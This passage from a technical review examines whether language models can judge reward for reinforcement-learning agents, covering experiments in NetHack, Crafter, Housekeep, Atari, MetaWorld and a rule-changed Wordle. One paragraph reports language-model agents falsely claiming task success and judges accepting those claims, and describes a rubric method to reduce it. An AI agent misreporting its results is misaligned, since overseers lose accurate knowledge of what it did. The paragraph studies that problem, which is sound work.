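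In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues tested both abilities in four different environments. MiniWob-Hard is a set of five small web tasks, such as ticking the right boxes on a page, that were difficult for earlier systems. Wordle and NetHack are the games already described, and MetaWorld simulates a robot arm that does tasks such as opening a drawer. The judge was Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, for MetaWorld's images. The agents received only the judged reward.

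Preference rewards were the only kind that worked in all four environments. Ratings from 0 to 5 did nearly as well in MiniWob but much worse in NetHack, and rewards based on embedding similarity did worst overall. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents trained on preference rewards averaged 89.9, compared with 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The 89.9 average overstates how well an unaided judge does, because it includes a MetaWorld judge that had received extra training.

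For comparison, GPT-4o chose the actions itself. Its prompt contained examples of good play and instructions to criticise and revise its answers. GPT-4o was more capable than either judge, yet it matched the preference-trained agents only in MiniWob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-4o when they chose the actions.

The agents practised and GPT-4o didn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate the difference between judging and acting. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also trained a language model to act. After a million steps of reinforcement learning, it succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 72% for an agent trained on preference rewards. A model trained to imitate expert demonstrations succeeded 87% of the time, but it needed a large set of demonstrations.

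To find out why acting was so hard, they tested whether the models understood what actions do. In one test, the model saw an observation and an action and had to pick the real next observation over a random one. The models did poorly on this test, where guessing would score 50%. In another test, the model had to write the next observation. The table gives its accuracy and what the judge's prompt contained in each environment.

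| Environment | What the judge reads | Background in the judge's prompt | Accuracy at predicting the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Code of a web page | Description of the task | 65% |
| Wordle | Text | Name of the game, meaning of the colours | 28% |
| NetHack | Text | Name of the game, advice on what to prefer | 0% |
| MetaWorld | Images | Description of the task | Not tested |

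The most striking result comes from NetHack, where the model never predicted the next observation correctly, but preferences from a language model still produced one of the best rewards available for the game. A model evidently does not need to know an environment well enough to simulate it in order to judge reward in it.

These results don't show that general understanding is enough. The prompts for NetHack and Wordle include the game's name and an instruction to recall what the judge knows about it. The MiniWob prompt limits the judge to the information in the two descriptions, so its success there is better evidence for the second view, although web pages are a familiar kind of text. In MetaWorld, the judge only has to decide whether an image satisfies the task. On one of the three tasks, the resulting reward led to success 15% of the time before the judge received extra training. Klissarov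 and colleagues attribute this to the judge's imperfect understanding of the task and suggest that it may miss small steps forward.

They also removed the step-by-step reasoning from the judge's prompts, which made no statistical difference. They think this is because judging a trajectory depends mainly on common sense and knowledge, where such reasoning rarely helps. That is plausible, but it groups common sense with knowledge, and a test of familiarity would have to separate them.

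### How a judge can rank events it could not predict

Predicting the next observation in NetHack is much harder than judging progress. Most of the level is hidden and chance decides many fights, so even an expert couldn't reliably write out what comes next. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the models' better accuracy in MiniWob to its pages being fully visible and always responding to an action in the same way. The 0% accuracy in NetHack is therefore a poor measure of how much the model knew about the game.

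A judge has a simpler question to answer. To choose correctly between observations $o_1$ and $o_2$, it needs only the sign of

$$V(o_1) - V(o_2),$$

where $V$ is the value function. It doesn't need either value, let alone every event on the way to the reward.

The grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal is a simple example. Suppose rewards are discounted by 1% per step ($\gamma = 0.99$) and the agent plays well from now on. The value of its position is about 0.9 if it has the key and is about 10 steps from the goal, and about 0.8 if it still has to fetch the key and is about 25 steps away. A judge that doesn't know the distances can still rank the two positions correctly, because it knows that keys open locked doors.

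Klissarov and colleagues trained a preference reward for this grid and plotted it over one attempt. Picking up the key and opening the door stood out as important steps. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the time another agent needed with the environment's own reward. This is probably the clearest case in which ordinary understanding was enough. But the key in this grid does what keys normally do, so a judge was bound to be right if it assumed that.

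Klissarov and colleagues also describe mathematically how a rough judgement of value helps an agent. Let $h(s)$ be the judge's estimate of how promising state $s$ is. The agent can then train on a changed reward and a smaller discount:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the environment's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $s'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the agent ignores the judge. As $\lambda$ falls, the agent relies more on the judge and looks less far ahead. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 20 steps away normally counts for 82% of its value. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it counts for about 10%, so the agent mostly has to learn about the near future and relies on $h$ for the rest.

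The drawback is that errors in $h$ carry over to the agent. How close the agent comes to the best possible result depends on the largest gap between $h$ and the true value function. A judge that gives credit for the wrong key could therefore seriously harm the agent's performance, even if it is right about everything else.

Measurements in three of the environments suggest that the judge's estimates were good. In Wordle, Klissarov and colleagues coded a near-optimal player and calculated its value function, which correlated almost perfectly with the preference reward. In NetHack and MetaWorld, the preference reward matched the value functions of agents late in training more closely than those of agents early in training. This makes sense if the judge's estimates are based on competent play, since a staircase down is worth more to a player who can survive below.

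Another experiment in the 2024 paper needed even less knowledge of the game. It replaced Motif's correction for repeated messages with a new prompt, which had the judge compare sequences of observations instead of single ones and discouraged it from preferring repetitive sequences. The agent did about as well as it had with the correction. A judge can recognise repetition without having read about NetHack, although this prompt also named the game. The method worked only when the judge kept comparing new play during training and the learned reward could use earlier observations.

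### Suggesting goals in Crafter

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to suggest goals rather than compare events. In its system, ELLM, software describes in words what the agent can see and is carrying. The model uses this description and a list of possible verbs to suggest goals such as "chop tree". In Crafter, the model was Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021.

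A caption then describes what the agent did. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the embeddings of this caption and any suggested goal, or zero if no goal scores above a set threshold. The agent can earn the reward for each goal only once per attempt. When Du and colleagues removed this limit, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

They also made Crafter harder to explore. The original game has a single "do" action that attacks a zombie or drinks water, depending on what is in front of the agent. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which gave 260 actions in all. Many of these make no sense, such as drinking a furnace, so an agent could waste a lot of time on them.

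Of the goals Codex suggested, 64.9% were sensible, suited the situation and were possible in Crafter. Another 13.6% didn't suit the situation, such as making a crafting table without wood, and 16.4% lacked common sense, such as mining grass. The remaining 5% or so, such as building a house, were impossible in the game.

The agent unlocked about 6 of the game's achievements per attempt. It unlocked 9 when an oracle rewarded exactly the sensible goals available at each moment, and fewer than 3 with methods based on novelty. One of the novelty methods rewarded any new combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, as long as the agent was facing the right object. ELLM did better than this method, which is good evidence that the language model's judgment of what was worth doing helped the agent.

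But this doesn't show where that sense came from. Du and colleagues describe Crafter as a 2D version of Minecraft. Their main prompt mentions only "a game", but the descriptions of what the agent sees and carries include skeletons, diamonds and crafting tables, from which many readers would recognise Minecraft. Even the suggestion to build a house, which is impossible in Crafter, is one a Minecraft player would make. We therefore can't tell from Crafter whether the suggestions came from common sense or from knowledge of Minecraft.

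The prompt also supplied many of the good suggestions. Its two worked examples contained seven, nearly half of the 15 different good actions that Codex suggested during training. Six of the ten good actions that earned the agent a reward were in the prompt.

Du and colleagues then tried a prompt with one example, two suggested goals and much longer instructions, including one to use knowledge of Minecraft. The share of good suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agent did about as well as before. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell whether naming Minecraft helped, but the result does show that the reward can still work when many suggestions are bad. Nearly a quarter of the goals under the new prompt were impossible, and these did no direct harm because an agent never earns a reward for something it can't do.

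A missing suggestion can be much more serious. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so ELLM gave no reward for making one. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning an important skill. They say that these errors are often due to missing domain knowledge, which counts against the second view.

The pickaxe may not be an example of missing knowledge, though, since it is also one of the first tools a player makes in Minecraft and Codex had probably read about it. ELLM required the model to come up with goals, which is closer to acting than to judging. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* draws the same distinction between assessing a given solution and listing the acceptable ones from scratch. If Du and colleagues had asked Codex whether the agent should make a wood pickaxe, it might well have answered yes,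 but they didn't use yes-or-no questions in Crafter. A judge like Motif's, which sees what the agent has already done, would at least have had a chance to recognise the pickaxe as progress.

Crafter also shows how much this approach depends on readable descriptions. The captions normally came from the simulator's own records, so they were correct. Du and colleagues also trained a captioning model on 847 descriptions by people and 900 synthetic ones. Performance dropped with its captions but remained fairly good. The agent sometimes missed a reward it had earned. For example, people described chopping grass as collecting a sapling, which is what the player gets from it, so the software never matched the caption to the goal "chop grass". The software also rewarded the agent for things it hadn't done, often because two achievements shared a word such as "wood". These errors came from how the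 software matched words, and a judge with perfect knowledge of Crafter would have been affected by them too.

### Tidying rooms in Housekeep

Housekeep is a better test of common sense, because no game guide contains the answers. A simulated robot has to move misplaced household objects to suitable places without being told where they belong. The correct placements come from asking many people. Du and colleagues used four rooms with five misplaced objects in each, including a lamp, a golf ball and a tin of herring fillets.

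Here the model did act as a judge. The software used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, to decide whether each object belonged in each possible place, and rewarded the robot for following the answers. The prompt gave three examples, one of which was that a dirty spoon doesn't belong on a chair. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the official placements.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
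|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct placements accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Wrong placements rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

The model was good at rejecting bad placements in every room, but how well it recognised correct ones varied widely. Each object has only a few correct places, so a single mistake considerably lowers its score for recognising correct placements. Some of the mistakes were also reasonable disagreements. For instance, the model accepted a vase on the living-room table and rejected a pan in the living-room cabinet, but the official answers were the opposite.

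In three of the four rooms, the robot put more objects in the right place with ELLM than with the novelty methods. It did much better in the first two rooms, where the judge was more accurate. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's errors affected training. That seems likely, but four rooms are too few to be sure, and the objects in the other two rooms may have been harder to move.

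Housekeep supports the view that a judge can direct an agent without a written guide to the environment. The model presumably knew about vases and kitchen sinks from ordinary text and didn't need to have read about this simulator. But the correct answers were people's common-sense opinions, so common sense was unlikely to mislead the judge much. Housekeep has no cases where an action looks like progress but isn't, such as opening the wrong door with a key.

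## The view that missing knowledge can be supplied

People who take the third view accept that a judge may lack facts about an environment, but they see pretraining as just one place to get them. Someone new to a board game can read the rules or watch a few turns, and soon tell a good move from a bad one. A language model can also take in new text while in use, so if only the blue key opens the door, a designer can write that in the judge's prompt. The model's owners can also train it further.

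The best argument for this view is that designers already supply a good deal of knowledge. Eureka's prompt contains the simulator's source code, ONI's prompt includes labelled NetHack messages as worked examples, and the Wordle prompts explain what the colours mean. To measure how much this help matters, researchers need to run the same judge with and without it, preferably in an environment the judge doesn't know. Few of the experiments below meet both conditions.

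### Reading the manual

Manuals are an obvious source of missing knowledge, because they are written for people who don't know the game. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, used the manuals of four Atari video games to generate reward. Their system, Read and Reward, works in two stages, partly because the language models they used couldn't process two or three pages at once. Much of a manual is also irrelevant, such as the trademark notice that opens the one for Ms. Pac-Man.

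In the first stage, a small model called RoBERTa copies passages that answer a fixed set of questions. Four are general, such as "What is the objective of the game?" The others ask what happens when the player hits each of ten objects, which the software chooses by how prominent their names are in the manual. For the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, the answer is "She gets gobbled up".

In the second stage, a larger question-answering model called Macaw receives these questions and answers, followed by the new question "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" The software compares the probabilities that Macaw assigns to "yes" and "no". "No" is more likely, so the agent receives a reward of −5 whenever it touches a ghost. If "yes" had been more likely, the reward would have been +5.

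Macaw does not observe the game. A simple rule registers a hit when the outlines of the agent and an object overlap. In three of the games, the software locates objects from the simulator's memory, after people have labelled about 15 frames by hand.

Atari games normally award points throughout play. Wu and colleagues gave the score only at the end of each game, which made the reward sparse, and trained agents with four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Each cell in the table shows the score without the extra reward, then with it.

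| Game | A2C | PPO | R2D1 | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 → −5 | −23 → −6 | −23 → −1 | −23 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 → 580 | 204 → 253 | 2116 → 3115 | 708 → 1000 |
| Breakout | 2 → 14 | 2 → 9 | 2 → 10 | 2 → 38 |

The extra reward helped in every case. Wu and colleagues also give averages over three runs for the first three algorithms, and most of these show an improvement too. But with A2C on Breakout, the average score falls from 2.1 to −4.5, although they claim a consistent improvement in the caption. Breakout players can only gain points, so the negative score may be a misprint. When the agents received points throughout play as usual, the extra reward sped up training but didn't raise the final score.

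When Wu and colleagues replaced each manual with the "Gameplay" section of the game's Wikipedia article, which can be less than four lines long, every score in the table stayed the same. This is a modest result because the system reduces each text to a yes or no for each object, and any two texts that lead to the same answers produce the same reward.

These results don't show that the manual was necessary. The comparison agents had no extra reward, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether Macaw would give the same answers without the manual. It might have, since most people would guess that ghosts should be avoided, and the useful advice in Tennis and Breakout is presumably to hit the ball. People have also written a lot about Atari games, as the Wikipedia test shows, so Macaw may have known the rules from pretraining. A false manual that described ghosts as valuable would have been a better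 test, because only a model that relied on the text would have answered "yes".

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player can eat ghosts for extra points after eating a power pellet. RoBERTa even extracted the official manual's advice to wait near a pellet and tease the ghosts. The designers supplied the rule about eating ghosts, but the reward doesn't reflect it, because the system only judges whether hitting a ghost is good in general and doesn't track the pellets. The agent therefore loses 5 points of reward for hitting a ghost even when eating it is the right move.

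*TextAtari* (2025), a set of Atari games converted into text, has a more useful design because it lets researchers compare two kinds of help. One version of the prompt contains excerpts from the game's manual, and another contains samples of play from a trained agent. However, the language models play the games and don't judge reward in them.

### Facts in the prompt

Designers can also write the facts down themselves. In their 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues tried this in MetaWorld, the simulated robot arm. They had language models write reward code that reads the robot's state as numbers, with and without giving the models what they call background functional knowledge. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

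| Model that wrote the code | Without functional knowledge | With functional knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 10% |

GPT-4o's improvement is strong evidence for the third view, because the model and the environment stayed the same and only the supplied knowledge changed. MetaWorld had been public for about five years, so information about it may well have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, but that exposure alone was not enough for the model to write a working reward.

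Klissarov and colleagues describe the knowledge as specialised and say that it guides the design of the reward, but they don't list its contents, so it is less clear what the models needed to know. The knowledge might only have covered which number gives the gripper's position. It might also have included advice on how to do the task, in which case the designers did part of the judging themselves.

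Llama 3's result shows that a model can have the facts and still fail to use them. Part of the difficulty is probably writing the code. A reward program has to combine the facts into a formula that gives sensible values at every step, and one wrong sign can ruin it. Comparing two observations is easier. In the same results, agents trained on the preferences of PaliGemma, a far smaller model, succeeded 72% of the time without functional knowledge, although that figure probably includes the extra training described below.

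Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of supplying rules to a model that judges each action directly. The model was Vicuna-30B, an open model from 2023. Given the state of the game and the agent's action, it outputs +1, 0 or −1, which the software adds to the environment's reward. One version of the prompt contains prior knowledge such as the rules of the game, and another doesn't.

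Including the game's rules in the judge's prompt made little difference. After 10,000 steps of training, agents in the card game Blackjack had an average reward of 0.40 without the rules and 0.45 with them. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the scores were 126.1 and 127.0. Deng and colleagues point out that Vicuna already had the knowledge needed for these games, so the rules could add little.

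The instruction to reason step by step mattered more. With the rules but without this instruction, the average reward in Blackjack was 0.32, about the same as with no judge. Deng and colleagues found that the model often did not use the information in the prompt and gave the same answer whatever the agent did. When they added complete examples instead, it tended to make up material that imitated them. The rules did little to help smaller judges, even with the instruction to reason. With the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2, the average reward was again 0.32.

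Even a perfect Blackjack player loses slightly on average under the usual rules, so the reported reward of 0.45 per hand suggests that the test was very short or the game was unusual. But Deng and colleagues' observation that the judge ignored its prompt doesn't depend on the scores, and it is consistent with Llama 3's failure in MetaWorld. Both experiments used models that are now old, and GPT-4o used the same kind of knowledge much better, which suggests that stronger models have less of this problem.

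### Samples of play

When an environment's rules haven't been written down, an agent can still act in it and record what happens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, gave a language model such records before asking for its assessments.

Zhang and colleagues first trained an agent with random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, and saved its play at regular intervals. Software turned short stretches of this play into captions. The language model assessed the captions from a general understanding of the environment, without knowing which task a later agent would have to do. Zhang and colleagues collected these assessments as reward code, preferences between two five-step stretches of play, and suggested goals.

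They also used the assessments more cautiously than Motif does. Each form yields a potential $\phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising state $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the environment's reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first, so almost everything cancels:

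$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = -\phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so in theory the extra reward doesn't affect which policy is best. Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent holds a key and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Picking up the key adds 0.99 to the reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the two actions. If the model rewards picking up the wrong key, the agent may learn more slowly, but the mistake doesn't make a bad policy optimal. This protection is useful when designers aren't sure that the judge understands the environment. It also requires a reward from the environment, so it can't help where the judge is the only source of reward.

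Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Crafter and in Minigrid, a family of simple grid worlds. In Minigrid, the agent usually had to walk to a particular object, such as a red ball, on a large map. The recorded play came from tasks in which the target was never purple and never a key. Agents trained with the language model's assessments still learned faster than the comparison agents when the target was a purple object or a key. The assessments also helped on larger maps and when the agent had to pick up an object or visit two in order. In Crafter, preferences and goals sped up learning on most tasks. The preference method queried the language model only about 2,000 times, compared with Motif's half a million pairs.

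These results show that a designer can reuse one set of assessments for many tasks. They are weaker evidence that the model learned from the records how the environment works. A purple key is a new target under the same rules, and a model needs only general knowledge to see that walking into walls is unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues' prompts also include a description of the environment, and the paper doesn't compare these prompts with ones that omit the recorded play. The model could instead have relied on the description and on what it had read about similar games.

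One of their tests does vary the experience, using records from an agent that acted at random. The method still worked well in Minigrid, but it helped less with making a wood pickaxe in Crafter. Random play rarely gets that far, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it limits the knowledge a language model can provide. There is another explanation for the preference method. If the records never show an agent making a pickaxe, the model can't label that event, however much it knows about pickaxes, and the reward network can't learn its value. The better records in Crafter came from an agent that was also learning from the game's own reward for achievements. Like Motif's dataset, they partly depended on a reward that a truly new environment might not offer.

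The results also depended on the language model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hurt the reward code most. It barely affected preferences and goals in Minigrid, but had a clearer effect on them in the crafting task. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 couldn't write valid code, but its preferences and goals were only slightly worse than those from the GPT models. A weak model can apparently use sampled play if designers only ask it for simple judgements.

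Records are more informative when they show how to succeed. In MetaWorld, Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o write reward code that works from images, and the resulting agents never succeeded. When the prompt included an expert demonstration, the agents succeeded 79% of the time. But someone must already have solved the task to produce a demonstration, and anyone who has one could also train an agent to imitate it.

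Records can also improve a judge when their outcomes are known. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses judges that accept a language-model agent's claim of success when the task has failed, in settings such as customer service. The method leaves the judge model unchanged and revises its rubric, the written instructions for judging, against a small set of trajectories. The environment's own check supplies the real outcomes of these trajectories, for example by inspecting a database after the conversation. The revised rubric can therefore include local facts about what counts as success that nobody had thought to write down. The method needs a reliable check for the first few trajectories, but not for the rest.

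### Fine-tuning the judge

Designers can also change the model itself, as Fan and colleagues did with MineCLIP. Klissarov and colleagues did something similar on a much smaller scale for sweep-into, a MetaWorld task in which the robot arm has to sweep a small object into a hole. This is the task on which PaliGemma's judgements led to only 15% success.

To find out why, they measured the model's perplexity on captions that describe images from the task. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower values mean that the model finds the text more expected. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is

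$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. PaliGemma's perplexity was 16.03, which means that it was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens each time. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign of poor understanding. The number is hard to interpret without a figure for tasks on which the judge did well, and a model can also find a caption surprising because of its style.

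They then had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and trained PaliGemma to produce the same captions. About 100 image-caption pairs and a few passes through the data were enough to greatly improve the agent's success. PaliGemma's scores hardly fell on any of four general tests of understanding images and text, and rose on one. By contrast, when Klissarov and colleagues trained the same model to act by imitating an expert, any significant improvement came with a loss of earlier knowledge. The caption result favours the third view, since a judge would gain little from learning about one robot if it lost its general understanding.

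Klissarov and colleagues present the experiment as a way to add knowledge that a model lacks. But the added knowledge probably had more to do with reading images than with rules. The judge only has to decide whether an image satisfies the task, and sweeping something into a hole is easy to understand. PaliGemma may have been unable to tell which part of the image was the hole, or whether the object was already in it. Captions of single images can teach that, but they contain little information about what will happen after an action.

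The captions could also have taught PaliGemma something about progress, if GPT-4o described the object as nearly in the hole. Giving the original PaliGemma GPT-4o's captions instead of the images could separate the two explanations. If it then judged correctly, it could already judge the task and had lacked only the ability to interpret the images. In either case, the new knowledge came from a stronger model that could already interpret the scene. For an environment that no available model can interpret, people would have to write the captions, though writing a hundred is not much work.

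### What designers still have to know

Supplying knowledge is easiest when someone already has it. A company's stock-control software may be missing from the web, but its staff know how it works and could explain it to a judge in a page or two. It is harder when an environment is new to everyone, because designers would have to rely on recorded play or on agents that learn a model of the environment from their own experience. Recorded play also has gaps. Five recorded steps can show that a yellow key didn't open the door, but not that an object the agent threw away would have saved it an hour later.

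Manuals leave out consequences that their authors expect readers to work out. The manual for Skiing explains that a skier who hits a tree loses time and that the fastest skier wins. It never states that hitting a tree lowers the score, so the judge has to connect two separate passages. This inference is short, and Macaw had RoBERTa's extracts to help. A judge of NetHack might have to connect many more passages. Some consequences, such as the hallucination loophole in the oracle task, don't follow from the manual.

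Long rule sets are also hard to apply. Current models can read far more than the few pages that were too much for Read and Reward, so fitting a rulebook into the prompt is no longer the main obstacle. But the judge still has to find the rule that matters for the two observations it is given, and notice when one rule overrides another, as the power pellet rule does for ghosts. If it misses the exception, it will fall back on the general rule or on its own common sense. Such a mistake would be hard to spot in Blackjack, where the prompt and the model's memory agree, but much easier to spot in a game whose written rules contradict what the judge has read elsewhere. One such game is the version of Wordle with changed colours, where a few hints in the prompt were enough to correct the judge.

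## Does the reward fail when only the rules change?

Klissarov and colleagues called this version Eldrow, which is Wordle spelled backwards. The player still guesses a hidden word and gets a colour for each letter, but the colours have new meanings. If a judge relies on what people have written about Wordle, it should read the colours by the old code and favour the wrong guesses. If designers can supply missing knowledge, explaining the new code should correct the mistake. The view that general understanding is enough predicts less here, because common sense can't reveal what green means in an arbitrary code.

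### What happened in Eldrow

In ordinary Wordle, the preference reward had followed the value function of a near-optimal player almost perfectly. Klissarov and colleagues estimated that value function by simulating many games, using 200 words from the official list. In Eldrow, using a judge with no extra training, they found that the reward correlated very poorly with the optimal value function. The vertical axis of their plot appears to run only from about −0.4 to 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they added hints about the new rules to the prompt, the correlation returned to the level of ordinary Wordle.

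Klissarov and colleagues also measured the model's perplexity on a written description of each set of rules, which was 6.97 for Eldrow and 5.06 for Wordle. On average, the model gave each token of the Eldrow description about 27% less probability. They considered this difference fairly small, so they tried hints rather than the fine-tuning they had used for the sweep-into task. We would expect a small difference if the two descriptions share most of their words, because swapping a few colour names barely raises perplexity, even though it can change the correct verdict on most pairs of guesses.

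If Eldrow only reassigns Wordle's three colours, it is exactly as hard as Wordle for an agent that knows neither game, and its captions contain as much information. In that case, neither a harder game nor poorer descriptions can explain why the reward is worse in Eldrow.

It is less clear that pretraining explains the failure. The standard Wordle prompt defines black as a letter that is not in the word, yellow as a letter that is in the word but in another position, and green as a letter in the right position. Klissarov and colleagues don't print the Eldrow prompt or say which colours they changed. They describe the successful prompt as the one with hints about the new rules, so the unsuccessful one was probably the standard prompt, with the old rules still in it. If so, they gave the judge the wrong rules, and a person who had never heard of Wordle would have made the same mistakes by following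 them. The failure would then be partly due to the prompt, not pretraining alone.

If the colour rules had been deleted instead but the name Wordle kept, the judge would have had to remember what the colours meant. Its failure would be good evidence that it relied on text about the game. If the name had been deleted as well, the judge would have had little to go on beyond a vague association between green and success.

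The recovery is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on what the first prompt contained. It shows that the model could use an explanation that contradicted what it had read about Wordle, which supports the view that designers can supply missing knowledge.

However, this test only measured correlation in one small game. Klissarov and colleagues don't report training an agent on the Eldrow reward, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good agent. This is because an agent seeks out the states with the highest reward, so a few overrated states can badly distort its behavior while hardly affecting the correlation.

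### Noise and reversal

A poor correlation can also affect an agent in different ways. Suppose the hidden word is CRANE and the judge compares two guesses, CRATE and MOIST. CRATE has four letters in the right place, and MOIST has no correct letters. The table shows what a judge that still uses the old code would choose. The two altered codes are only illustrations.

| Colour code | Colours for CRATE | Colours for MOIST | Judge's choice |
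|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wordle | green, green, green, black, green | all black | CRATE |
| Green and yellow swapped | yellow, yellow, yellow, black, yellow | all black | CRATE |
| Green and black swapped | black, black, black, green, black | all green | MOIST |

When green and yellow are swapped, the judge gets the letters' positions wrong but still makes the right choice here. When green and black are swapped, it chooses the worse guess and would even count MOIST as the solution.

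The effect on the reward follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the judge picks the better of two states with probability $q$. Over many labels, the cross-entropy loss is smallest when the fitted reward also gives the better state a probability $q$ of winning the comparison, which requires a reward gap of

$$r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

| How often the judge picks the better state | Fitted reward gap |
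|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

A judge that guesses at random produces no gap, so the agent learns nothing about these two states. A judge that is right 60% of the time produces a weak signal in the right direction, and more labels reduce the noise. If this judge compares the same two states 100 times and its errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right about 97% of the time.

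A judge that is right only 20% of the time gives a clear signal in the wrong direction, and more labels make the reversed order more certain. This can happen when a judge confidently applies old rules to a changed game. The agent then gets more reward for reaching the worse state, and a better learning algorithm gets it there faster. If the agent also receives a reward from the environment, a reversed judged reward works against that reward, while a weak one leaves it mostly intact.

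Allowing the judge to answer "none" limits the harm from its ignorance if it uses that answer when it is unsure. Motif's loss counts each "none" as half a vote for either state. A judge that answers correctly half the time and otherwise says "none" therefore has the same effect as one that is right 75% of the time, and both produce a reward gap of 1.10 between the two states. If the judge always says "none", the gap is zero. But a judge that is confident about the rules, even wrongly, is unlikely to answer "none".

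A judge can have high overall accuracy even if it usually gets a changed rule backwards. In a grid world where the blue key now opens the door instead of the yellow one, 10% of the judge's comparisons might depend on which key is correct. If the judge is right on 20% of those comparisons and 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 83%, but an agent trained on its judgments would learn to fetch the wrong key.

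A correlation near zero in Eldrow could therefore come from random verdicts on all pairs, or from a mixture of correct and reversed ones. To tell which, researchers would have to sort the judge's verdicts by what each pair depends on, which Klissarov and colleagues don't do.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The judge can easily apply the old code to Eldrow because the letters and colours look familiar, but it has no old rules to apply in an environment full of unknown names and objects. In that case, a model fine-tuned to give scores may fall back on a fixed score, as Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

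They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to read a question with a proposed answer and predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions came from standard collections of multiple-choice exam questions and trivia. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they tested the original model on it. For trivia, they took 12 answers from the model and counted the wrong ones.

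Kang and colleagues trained two reward models, each on a different set of examples. In both sets, half of the proposed answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in the first set and all wrong in the second. Both models learned to distinguish right from wrong answers to familiar questions. But as the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answers were correct.

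Their explanation is that a model can't easily learn which unfamiliar answers are right, but it can still reduce its loss by learning one good guess for all of them. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the best single guess is the average label:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the labels of the $n$ unfamiliar training examples. If 70% of them had the label 1, the model would tend to predict 0.7 for anything it didn't recognise.

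An agent can't learn which state is better from a constant score, but the score can still do harm. Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step, finishing the task ends the attempt, and each reward counts 1% less than the one before. The total is about 9.6 if the agent finishes in 10 steps and about 63 if it takes 100, so the agent would learn to avoid finishing. A constant score of 0 wouldn't have this effect.

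High scores for unfamiliar inputs also did more harm in Kang and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning experiments, which trained Llama 2 to write biographies and summaries of books and films. An automatic fact-checker labelled the examples for the reward models, giving 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. One reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true claims unfamiliar to Llama 2, so this reward model learned to give high scores to claims it couldn't check. The other, which Kang and colleagues call conservative, learned from Llama 2's own texts. Llama 2 mostly made false claims about unfamiliar subjects, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

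Training with the conservative reward model led to more accurate texts. In biographies, 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for the other reward model. In plot summaries, 80% were true, compared with 54%.

These experiments test unknown facts, not changed rules. They also use models fine-tuned to produce scores, whereas Motif's judge is a general chat model that compares captions. They are most relevant to a judge fine-tuned on scored examples from other environments. If most of the training examples the judge didn't understand showed success, it may score generously in an environment it doesn't understand.

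### Changed rules outside reward

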